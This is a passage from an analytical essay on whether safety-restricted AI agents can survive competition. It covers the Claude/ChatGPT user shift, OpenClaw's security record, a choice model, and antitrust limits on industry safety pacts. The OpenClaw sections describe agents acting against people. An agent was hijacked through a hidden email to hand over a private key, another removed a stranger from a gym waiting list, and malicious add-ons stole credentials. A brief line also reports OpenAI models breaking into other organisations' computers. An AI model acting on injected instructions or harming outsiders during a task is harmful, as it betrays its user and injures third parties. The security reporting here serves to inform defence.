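Calls to leave ChatGPT spread quickly, many of them under the name QuitGPT, a campaign that had started in January. Most of the widely quoted figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, and appear in Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. The campaign's own count appears in Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

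| Measure | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT, 28 February | 295% more than the day before | Sensor Tower |
| US downloads of Claude | Up 37% on 27 February and another 51% on 28 February | Sensor Tower |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT, 28 February | 775% more than the day before | Sensor Tower |
| New Claude sign-ups, first week of March | More than 1 million a day | Anthropic |
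| QuitGPT signatures | 2.5 million | The campaign |

The rise in uninstalls was less dramatic than it sounds. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged about three times the previous month's level, so the extra uninstalls equaled roughly eight ordinary days' worth. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday but were only 2% below the previous week, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Visits to its website fell more, by 17% from the week before. Even if everyone who signed the QuitGPT petition had left, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3% of its roughly 900 million weekly users.

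Alberto also considered a scenario in which 10 million people leave, 5% of them subscribers. OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, or 0.4% of its 2026 revenue target.

Losses on that scale would be hard to detect in the user totals, and nobody seems to have detected any. University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) quotes Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor there, who said OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" immediately afterward while Anthropic's "went way up". He thinks the publicity brought new people to AI assistants in general. By July, ChatGPT had close to 1 billion weekly users, according to internal company data reported in Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026).

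### Did users reward safety?

O'Brien and Toropin attribute the surge to people siding with Anthropic's moral stance. Apptopia, another company that measures app use, disagreed at the time. Its *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) for March called Claude's success "largely a case of product advancement and app install campaigns".

Apptopia bases its case on what happened before the dispute. ChatGPT's share of daily US users among the seven biggest chatbot apps had fallen from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February, and Google's Gemini had gained the most. Claude was also climbing in Apple's app store before the administration acted. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th on 28 January, and AgentWiki's *Claude App Store Surge* puts it sixth on 25 February and fourth a day later. Anthropic had also advertised Claude during the Super Bowl earlier that month.

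Grok, whose looser content policy attracts some of its users, grew from 1.6% to 15.2% of the US app market in the year to January, gaining more on ChatGPT than any competitor except Google (Fortune, 2026). Its ties to the social network X probably helped, so this isn't clear evidence of demand for permissiveness. But anyone who attributes Claude's growth to demand for safety would have to explain why Grok's growth doesn't count against that reading.

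Still, Apptopia wrote its March brief before it had that month's figures. Its April brief showed that Claude's daily US users had risen 167% in a month and its downloads had nearly tripled to 7.4 million. Steady product improvements don't usually produce a jump like that. The most likely explanation is that an app already near the top of the charts got a great deal of free publicity, much of it flattering.

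The new users were not necessarily responding to safety. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people leaving ChatGPT also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Trump. Some were surely protesting against the administration. The difference between the companies' rules was also smaller than the headlines suggested. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections, though it later had to amend its agreements.

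Anthropic's limits also added no friction for ordinary users. Someone who uses Claude to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet will never run into a rule about autonomous weapons. By Herley's test, even mild approval of Anthropic was therefore enough reason to prefer its product.

The Pentagon was the customer that the restrictions actually affected, and it had a replacement within hours. Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons for the Pentagon, said it would also look for other models and expected little disruption. This part of the episode is closer to what happens when a restricted agent blocks something its user wants, and here Anthropic lost the customer. The Pentagon was not a normal customer, since it could also threaten its supplier with government sanctions. But the case shows that a company can easily lose a customer over a restriction that people unaffected by it approve of.

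### Whether the new users stayed

Downloading an app in protest is free, and people can stop using it within a day, so later use is more informative. Apptopia's monthly figures for daily US users of the main chatbot apps show that Claude kept growing after news coverage faded. The April shares come from Apptopia's May brief.

| 2026 | Claude's share | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
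| February | About 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

Most of the users who arrived in March seem to have stayed for more than a few weeks, since Claude's share did not drop in April. It kept rising until July, when it reached 16.6%, and then slipped to 14.4% in August, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) for September. By then, Claude's daily users were 12.4% below their June peak and its monthly downloads were 57% below their March high.

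Claude's decline in June was about average for the category, so it isn't clear evidence that users left because of that month's backlash over restrictions on Claude Fable 5. Excluding Microsoft's Copilot, which was being merged into another app, daily users across the category fell 13.9% from their May peak.

Most of Claude's new users kept using ChatGPT, at least on their phones. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports that Claude's daily US users had grown about twelvefold from the start of the year to June, so the great majority of them must have been new. In May, 65.8% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January.

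Paying customers favoured Claude more clearly. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* tracks 2,439 Americans through email receipts, all of whom were paying for both products at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 24.7% paid only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT, while about two-thirds still paid for both. However, these people had chosen Claude before the dispute and liked it enough to pay for a second subscription, so their behaviour can't show whether people who came because of the dispute were loyal. Some of the 2,439 may also have dropped ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon.

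Apptopia's figures do show that a provider known for restrictions can keep many ordinary users for several months. Any refusals these users met from Claude did not drive most of them away. However, they were using a chatbot on a phone, where restrictions seldom interrupt anything, and the figures exclude coding agents.

### OpenClaw's rise

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs continuously on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands, manage files and use any online service for which it has a password or access key. OpenClaw has no language model of its own, so the user connects it to one from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider.

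OpenClaw became famous in late January 2026. According to Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*, it gained over 20,000 GitHub stars in one day and caused a shortage of Mac minis in several American shops because people wanted a separate computer to run it on. Its name changed twice, the first time because Anthropic objected to the resemblance to "Claude". By mid-February, somebody had paid $70 million for the address AI.com and was promoting it as an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. Willison (2026) thought it looked like vaporware, since visitors could only reserve a name there.

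Warnings about OpenClaw's security came just as fast. Cisco's security researchers called it both "groundbreaking" and "an absolute nightmare", SecurityWeek reports. The research firm Gartner described its risks as "unacceptable" and its design as "insecure by default", according to Security Boulevard's *The 'Absolute Nightmare' in Your DMs*. An audit in January had found 512 vulnerabilities, eight of them critical. Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud still offered one-click installation.

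Many people left their agents open to the internet. In January, a researcher found nearly a thousand installations that anyone could enter without a password. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that by late March, live checks were finding more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, and that over 15,000 of these had known flaws that would let an attacker run commands. The usual causes of exposure were misconfigured software, cloud hosting, or a deliberate choice by the user.

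### How much harm it did

Most of the frightening examples were demonstrations. One researcher emailed hidden instructions to an inbox that OpenClaw could read, and the agent handed over a private key from the computer. Another got into strangers' installations, found months of chat history, and could send messages in the owners' names. A flaw that let a malicious web page take over the agent in one click affected every version before 29 January, but the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* said there was no confirmed widespread exploitation.

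The clearest real attacks came through skills, add-ons that teach the agent new tasks. In less than a week, criminals published more than 230 malicious skills disguised as things like trading bots, and users downloaded them thousands of times. The skills tricked people into installing a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The security company Snyk scanned nearly 4,000 skills and confirmed that 76, almost 2%, contained malicious code. Someone who installed ten at random would have had about a one in six chance of getting at least one malicious skill. Real users don't pick at random, but this threat was much more common than the rare ones Herley thought people were right to ignore.

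Harm to outsiders is harder to find. In August, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) described an agent that reportedly removed someone from a waiting list. The damage was tiny, but the person who lost the place had never agreed to deal with an agent, and the agent's owner had no obvious reason to mind.

Reports of bans are few and come from weak sources. Tuychiev's *Is OpenClaw Safe?* mentions bans at two companies, Massive and Valere, and restrictions from CNCERT, China's computer emergency centre. Particle.news' *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger* reports a warning notice from China's industry ministry.

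### More safeguards and a new owner

OpenClaw became less permissive over time. The project started scanning skills for malware with VirusTotal, and its developers fixed flaws quickly. OpenClaw says it received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which it published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that from around the start of April, new versions ran commands inside a sandbox by default if the computer had one available.

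Before that change, hardly anyone seems to have added isolation themselves. *AgentWorm* (2026) examined 104 publicly posted configuration files, and none of those from a real deployment had a sandbox or limits on commands. In 29 of them, the owners had set up a login for the agent, so they had thought about security but still left the agent unconfined. People who post their settings online may not be typical, and some may have isolated the whole machine, which the file wouldn't show.

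In February, Steinberger joined OpenAI. On his blog, steipete, he wrote that his next mission was "to build an agent that even my mum can use". OpenClaw now belongs to an American non-profit foundation, announced in July, whose donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions and leads a team inside OpenAI that works on improving OpenClaw.

Larger companies have since built more controlled versions. OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation lists NemoClaw, Nvidia's combination of the agent with a secure environment, and Microsoft Scout, which adds controls for businesses. A third variant, SeClaw, puts security first. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) notes that part of SeClaw's advantage comes from doing less, for instance by leaving out certain plug-ins.

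Security specialists were still worried late in the year. In November 2026, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) described the agent as very useful but a major security challenge.

### What the popularity figures measure

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 370,000 GitHub stars by August 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project for free. In a survey for *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), 83% of the developers surveyed gave stars one of the two highest scores as a measure of a project's popularity. But people also star projects to bookmark them, as *Understanding the Factors that Impact the Popularity of GitHub Repositories* (2016) notes, and they can do so without installing them. Projects can also buy stars on a black market, which *Six Million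 (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes, although there is no sign that OpenClaw did.

Stars also don't measure how many people stopped using OpenClaw, because the total doesn't fall when someone uninstalls the program. New projects tend to collect stars fastest right after release. OpenClaw had more than 100,000 by mid-February, so it gained roughly 1,500 a day over the next six months, compared with 20,000 on its best day in January. That fits a burst of curiosity followed by steadier interest.

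GitHub stars could undercount OpenClaw's users as well as overcount them. The 500,000 exposed installations in March already outnumbered the stars OpenClaw had in August, although one person can run several installations. People who used a cloud company's one-click service may never have visited GitHub.

The foundation reports 4.5 million "new claws" a week. This number probably includes repeat installations, test copies and agents that other software creates automatically, since 4.5 million new people a week would add more than 200 million users a year, which is hard to believe. OpenClaw's current use is certainly large, but nobody has published a count of the people who still use it each week.

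### Fewer limits or more abilities

In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), security executive Ben Seri said he thought the lack of limits was the attraction: "The only rule is that it has no rules." Or people may have wanted an assistant that was always on, worked through their usual messaging app and could use all their accounts. The restricted products didn't offer such an assistant in January 2026, so people would have accepted the missing safeguards to get one.

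Ma and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They collected Reddit posts from the end of January to late April 2026 and used a language model to sort 73,093 first-hand accounts by what the user cared about and whether OpenClaw had delivered it. Of these posts, 72% were mainly about whether the agent worked, what it could do alone, or what it cost. Fewer than 3% were mainly about approval requests and other points where the user steps in. Users were satisfied in 68% of that small group, compared with 55% of all posts and 35% of posts about resource use and cost.

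If escape from approval prompts had been the main attraction, people would probably have talked about it more. But OpenClaw asks for little approval, so its users may take the freedom for granted. Some did object when it asked. One person wanted to stop the agent from requesting permission for things they had already told it to do, because "it continues to interrupt the workflow". Others kept giving it more access, including one who planned to get theirs "a phone number, and access to a debit card".

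But users also set their own limits. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Another let it do all the work of contacting websites on the condition that "nothing sends without a human". Ma and colleagues found that people were comfortable setting limits beforehand and checking results afterwards, but resented having to answer questions in the middle of a job.

OpenClaw was also hard to use. People struggled to install it, paid for activity they hadn't requested, and had set-ups that worked one day and failed the next. One user found the agent calling an expensive model 48 times a day just to check whether anything was scheduled. Almost any restricted product would have been less trouble, so the number of people who put up with OpenClaw suggests that they wanted its abilities more than ease of use.

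*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) similarly found that people were keener to use OpenClaw if they thought it was intelligent, personalised and better than the alternatives, and less keen if they worried about privacy and risk. Those worries evidently did not deter enough people to slow OpenClaw's growth much.

This distinction has limits, because some abilities require the access that makes them dangerous. An agent has to read email to answer it, and a malicious email can hijack an agent that reads it. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman that more access makes these systems more fun and interesting "but also more dangerous". Other weaknesses, such as skills that stole passwords and a control panel open to strangers, gave users nothing they wanted, and the project could fix much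 of this without making the agent less capable.

### What the cases say about daily use

| | Claude | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who bore the friction of the limits | The Pentagon and its contractors | Users, though there were few limits to bear |
| How visible the restraint was | Front-page news for a week | The warnings were prominent, but users could easily overlook their own agent's settings |
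| What people gained by choosing it | A good chatbot and a chance to protest | Abilities that restricted agents lacked |
| Who was at risk without limits | People under surveillance or in war zones | Mostly the user, sometimes a stranger |

The new Claude users didn't have to judge how safe the product was. They knew from the news that one company had refused and another had agreed, and they could respond by downloading a free app. Safeguards in an everyday agent get no such publicity. A programmer notices a sandbox when it blocks something but has no way to notice a deletion it prevented. The episode therefore shows that restraint can win customers when it is public and someone else bears the burden, but not that people will put up with a restricted agent every day.

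OpenClaw is better evidence about agents than the Claude surge, since its users gave it real access to their own accounts. Its adoption shows that many people will take on serious risk to themselves for something new and useful. But it isn't evidence that they would leave a restricted agent that could do the same things, because almost no such agent existed for the first few months. NemoClaw and Microsoft Scout make that comparison possible, but their makers haven't published figures showing whether individuals choose them over OpenClaw.

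The same person could easily have taken part in both episodes. Kaspersky advised anyone who insisted on running OpenClaw to connect it to Claude Opus 4.5, which it considered the best model at spotting hidden instructions, and several of the Reddit users were paying for Claude models. Anthropic still earns revenue from customers who use Claude through OpenClaw, and Claude can still refuse their harmful requests. But the approval prompts and the sandbox are part of Claude Code, so these customers do not get them.

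## When a restricted agent can survive competition

A restricted agent can stay in business without being most people's first choice. It needs enough users who think its benefits are worth the friction. A simple model of one user's decision helps show who those users might be.

### One user's monthly choice

Someone choosing between a restricted agent and a permissive one compares their quality and price, then sets the extra friction against the harm that the restrictions would prevent. A self-interested user counts only the harm that would fall on them, and only as much of it as they notice. In symbols, the user picks the restricted agent when

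A + m·s·ΔH > ΔB

A is the restricted agent's advantage in quality and price, in dollars a month, and is negative if the agent is worse or more expensive. ΔH is the expected harm that the restrictions prevent, s is the user's share of that harm, and ΔB is the extra friction from the restrictions. m is how fully the user perceives the risk, from 0 for someone who never thinks about it to 1 for someone who judges it correctly.

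In an illustrative month, the two agents are equally good and cost the same, so A is zero. The restrictions take time and patience worth $12 to the user and prevent $40 of expected harm. Half of that harm would fall on the user (s = 0.5), who perceives half of the risk (m = 0.5). The user therefore values this protection at 0.5 × 0.5 × $40 = $10, which is less than $12, and picks the permissive agent. This is a mistake even for a selfish user, who gives up $20 of protection to avoid $12 of inconvenience, and other people lose another $20 of protection.

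Any one of three changes would lead the user to choose the restricted agent instead. Its provider could cut the cost of friction to $8. The user could learn the true risk, which would raise the cost they assign to it to $20. Or a new law could make the permissive agent's provider pay for the $20 of harm to other people, and that provider could raise its price by $20.

Switching costs favour whichever agent the user already has. Suppose switching takes three hours, worth $180 at $60 an hour, or $15 a month spread over a year. A user of the restricted agent won't leave to gain $2 a month, but a user of the permissive agent won't switch either unless the gain is more than $15 a month. The price rise is the only one of the three changes that offers that much.

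| Case (illustrative) | Restricted agent's net advantage | New user picks | User of the permissive agent | New users who pick the restricted agent if friction varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −$2 | Permissive | Stays | 42% |
| Friction cut to $8 | +$2 | Restricted | Stays | 63% |
| Full perception of the risk | +$8 | Restricted | Stays | 83% |
| Permissive agent costs $20 more | +$18 | Restricted | Moves | 100% |

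The last column assumes that friction varies between users, spread evenly from zero to twice the average. Even at the starting point, where the average user prefers the permissive agent, the restricted one attracts 42% of new users, which could easily be enough for it to survive.

The model assumes that people use one agent for everything. If they use two, a restricted provider can win the monthly comparison and still lose the tasks it refuses.

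### Ways to keep users

In the example, a quality advantage worth just over $2 a month would win the user. Better capability is probably the easiest advantage to sell, because people find out within days whether an agent does good work but may use it for years without seeing the accident that a safeguard prevents. This advantage only helps if users can't get the better model without the restrictions. As Claude's use through OpenClaw shows, a lead in capability protects refusals better than it protects sandboxes and approval prompts.

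A lead may also attract more users than its size suggests. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi et al., 2026) simulated ten users who chose among competing AI systems to answer factual questions and adjusted their preferences based on whether the answers were correct. In one simulation, the most accurate system took 58% of the questions in the second half, twice the 29% share proportional to its test score. When the same system entered another simulation halfway through, it still took 36%, more than any other.

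Kim and colleagues' results hardly support their further suggestion that a newcomer struggles to win its fair share of a concentrated market. The newcomer there took 12.0% of the questions, compared with a proportional share of 13.2%, and it did no better (11.6%) in the simulation where it had been present from the start. The simulations also relied on ten simulated users who care only about accuracy, so they are weak evidence about real users.

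A provider can also look for customers who bear more of the harm and notice more of the risk. A bank or hospital pays for much of the damage its employees' agents do, and it employs people to think about that risk. If it would bear 90% of the harm in the example and perceives 90% of the risk, it values the protection at $32, compared with $12 of friction.

Such a segment can be small and still support a provider. A study described by the University of Maryland tracked mobile apps worldwide up to December 2025. Claude had under 1% of the market and Gemini about 12%, but Claude earned more than 40 times as much per user. At that ratio, Claude needed only 0.3% of the market to match Gemini's revenue. The researchers call this a premium strategy and warn that it works only while the product stays clearly different as competitors improve. The figures give no evidence that customers paid the premium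 for safety, and Claude's strengths in coding and long documents are a more obvious reason.

Reducing friction is the option the provider controls most directly, but it works only if the restrictions still prevent most of the harm. In the example, if the provider cuts friction by a third, to $8, the restrictions must still prevent more than $32 of the original $40 of harm. If the change also removes a quarter of the protection, the user counts only $7.50 of benefit against $8 of friction and goes back to the permissive agent.

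A restricted agent could also survive if the government imposed the same restrictions on every provider. Users could not avoid the restrictions by switching, so they would choose by quality and price. A law that makes providers pay for the harm their agents cause would have a similar effect, because it would raise the price of a permissive agent whether or not its maker cares about the damage.

Binding rules are the only route on which harm to strangers affects the user's choice. Otherwise, the user's comparison leaves out the strangers' part of the loss, (1 − s)·ΔH. If it rose from $20 to $2,000 a month in the example, the user would still count $10 and still pick the permissive agent. A better model, a cautious employer or lower friction may lead users to the restricted agent anyway, and strangers then benefit as a side effect. But a provider that depends on these routes has a commercial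 reason to keep the safeguards that protect its customers and trim those that protect only other people, since the latter add friction without a benefit that customers count.

Users who care about harm to others are an exception, but they would have to care a fair amount. In the example, they would choose the restricted agent only if they cared about strangers' losses more than a fifth as much as their own.

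### The argument that competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes this argument. Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and a careless winner is more likely to cause a disaster. The danger grows with the number of teams, how much each would hate to see another win, and how much they know about each other's progress, since a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. The danger shrinks when a team's speed depends much more on its ability than on how little care it takes, because cutting corners then gains it little.

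Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied similar reasoning to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accepted that customers, courts and regulators give companies some reason to build safe products, but argued that competition to be first can still push each company to take less care than it would like. None wants to slow down alone, even though all of them might prefer a slower race. They thought companies were more likely to cooperate if they trusted each other, shared the gains and had little to lose if a rival broke its word.

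The choice model leads to the same trap. Suppose two providers offer equally good products at the same price, and each must decide whether to restrict its agent. Friction varies among their users as in the table above. If both providers make the same decision, they split new users evenly.

| Share of new users a provider wins | Rival restricts | Rival is permissive |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts | 50% | 42% |
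| It is permissive | 58% | 50% |

A provider gains 8 percentage points of market share by being permissive, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop their restrictions, and each ends up with the same 50% share it would have had if both had kept them. For every 100 users, dropping the restrictions saves $1,200 of friction a month and causes $4,000 of harm.

If users fully perceive the risk, a restricted agent wins 83% of new users against a permissive rival, and both providers do better by restricting their agents. Competition pushes providers toward the kind of agent most users prefer, so it can lead to a race to the bottom or a race to the top, depending on how much of the harm users bear and notice.

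A restricted provider should do somewhat better in real markets than in this table. When two products are identical, customers have little to compare except price, so a company may earn more by serving the 42% who prefer its restrictions than by copying its rival. The race in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model also has a single winner, whereas several AI assistants have grown at the same time. The University of Maryland researchers found that every major model launch they tracked coincided with growth across the whole market. They expect simultaneous growth to become harder as the market's growth slows and investors' money gets scarcer.

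Competition between users makes it harder for a restricted agent to survive. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that bargain for people. Each person does better with an agent that is less eager to reach a deal, but if everyone picks such an agent, deals that would have helped both sides can fall through. Something similar probably happens with friction. A freelance programmer whose competitors all use permissive agents may lose contracts as well as time by waiting for approvals, so ΔB rises as permissive agents spread.

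### The case that safety is part of quality

A safe agent deletes fewer files and sends fewer embarrassing emails, so people might buy it for the same reason they buy a reliable car. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expressed this idea at the White House in September 2026 when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

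Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a more detailed theory, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can show by example that responsible practices are possible and then rely on "market-like forces" to spread them. Rivals can adopt the safety methods that the company publishes. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

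This mechanism is plausible, but it works mainly through employees. Amodei says only that "sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers". A skilled researcher can refuse to work for a company that endangers the public, and the company may find that researcher hard to replace. Harm to outsiders can therefore affect what a provider does even when its users ignore it. The size of this effect is hard to judge from Amodei's account, because he is the chief executive of a company that benefits from the story.

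Amodei also admits that although the leading company has the most influence over the others, staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A provider that sells restrictions together with better capability has the same problem, because it relies on having the best model and can't easily slow down.

Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, prefers to compare AI with airlines. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he asks what would happen if people judged AI as they judge an airline, by whether it runs on time and hasn't crashed for years. In the choice model, s and m are both high for airlines because passengers bear a large share of the harm from a crash and hear about every one. But when an agent damages someone else's server, its user neither bears much of the harm nor hears about it.

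Regulators ground planes that fail inspection, so airline safety doesn't depend on passengers choosing safe airlines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses aviation to argue for regulation and proposes that a government be able to block the release of a dangerous model.

### What providers did under pressure

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports both sides. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 reflected the erosion argument by letting the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 about the "intense competitive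 pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

Other decisions favored more safety. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

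Few examples of a race to the top are quicker. But OpenAI lost no users by matching the promise, because evaluators in a company's offices add no friction for the person using its agent. A comparison with decisions from earlier in the year suggests that this lack of friction matters.

| Decision in 2026 | Direction | Friction for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its limits on military use | Held, at the cost of a customer | None |
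| OpenClaw scans add-ons and runs commands in a sandbox where available | Tighter | Little, until a task needs outside access |
| Anthropic relaxes its curbs on AI research with Fable 5 | Looser | High for researchers, who complained loudly |
| Claude Code moves subscribers from prompts to automated review | A different safeguard | Lower than before |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise access to outside evaluators | Tighter | None |

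Providers tightened limits where users would hardly notice or were themselves in danger, and loosened them where they got in users' way, roughly as the choice model predicts. But the sample is only five decisions, most of them made by two companies, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. Ordinary users' demand also doesn't fully explain Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which risked government sanctions. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or part of its lead on many occasions.

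OpenAI's behaviour in late September was harder to classify. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, according to Basu, it launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and a New York Times report revealed that executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers. The delay may be sincere, but it was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

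Commercial results rule out the strongest version of the erosion argument, in which a company known for its restrictions can't survive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei complained about it. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was raising money at roughly $1.4 trillion. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

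These figures are much weaker evidence on whether restrictions helped. Businesses may have bought Claude because it writes good code and tolerated its refusals, or because an audited supplier reassures their lawyers, and total revenue would look the same either way. Comparing two agents built on the same model but with different limits would separate these explanations. Company valuations can't provide that comparison because investors value each company as a whole.

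The leading American laboratories have lost much of their share of OpenRouter's traffic at the cheaper end of the market. Developers who changed models there probably cared more about price than about refusals, but in the choice model a lower price counts as much as less friction. If a restricted agent costs $30 a month more than its rival, a good safety record is far from enough to keep the user in the example.

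### Agreements between rivals

If both providers in the two-company table could promise to keep their restrictions, each would still win half of the new users and strangers would be safer. Amodei similarly says that companies could slow the development of new models together "without sacrificing commercial advantage", though he warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult.

The difficulty is antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the court held, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

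Amodei therefore asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

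On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that an agreement to slow progress makes a subscription worth less than it would be under full competition. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they are seeking an injunction and triple damages.

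The complaint relies on executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret minutes, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, which could discourage other companies from asking permission. The plaintiffs will still have to persuade a court that the executives made an agreement, because several executives can publicly favor the same idea without agreeing to do anything.

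The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani reports that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but call collective restraint a "shortcut" around individual accountability. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control safety through private deals. Their position is weak because it permits only unilateral restraint, which puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. In the two-company table, the provider that restricts alone falls to 42%.

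Their suspicion of private agreements is still reasonable. A company that leads the market gains if everyone slows down, and a provider with strict safeguards gains if its rivals must adopt them too. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that Trump administration officials used that phrase to dismiss the companies' request. It describes the exemption they sought as broad, whereas Amodei had called for a narrow one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and argues for a different structure for safety talks. A safety rule can still be useful if the companies proposing it have selfish motives, but those motives are a good reason to have someone else write it.

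Companies may not need an antitrust waiver for all joint safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal avenues leave more room for such work than the debate suggests, though the protection and oversight they provide vary. Sharing a method for detecting hijacked agents seems much easier to defend than jointly deciding to withhold a feature that customers want. Withholding the feature would do more to stop a race to the bottom, but it is riskier for the same reason. An American waiver would not settle the matter abroad, and Constantin notes that companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe.

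Eleven days after the lawsuit, rivals made an agreement with the president's blessing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed up to four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board

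They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, so a signatory that breaks it risks mainly embarrassment.

The accord also leaves out many providers that a user might turn to after a refusal, including the foundation behind OpenClaw and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. If every signatory restricted its agents in the same way, an equally good outsider that stayed permissive would win 58% of new users in the illustrative case. That outsider has fewer competitors for these users when the leaders cooperate more fully.

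### Rules that bind every provider

A law avoids both problems because it can cover companies that would never sign an accord and doesn't depend on a private deal. Anthropic supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to be more open about safety. Amodei now wants mandatory outside testing of models above a certain level of computing power. In his November essay, he also proposes embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Any such federal law looks difficult to pass for now, because Trump has rejected calls for regulation and says companies should police themselves.

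The proposed tests also cover only some of the harm that agents do to strangers. They would be limited to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Such a rule could stop a provider from winning customers with a model that readily breaks into hospitals, but it would do little about an agent that writes a scam email, deletes a colleague's work or takes someone's place on a waiting list.

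OpenClaw shows another gap, because a test for large models would cover only the model its user connects. The user could choose a model that passed every test and still run OpenClaw without a sandbox or approval prompts. To cover everyday agents, a law would have to set requirements for the software that carries out the actions as well as for the model.

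## Default settings and automated review

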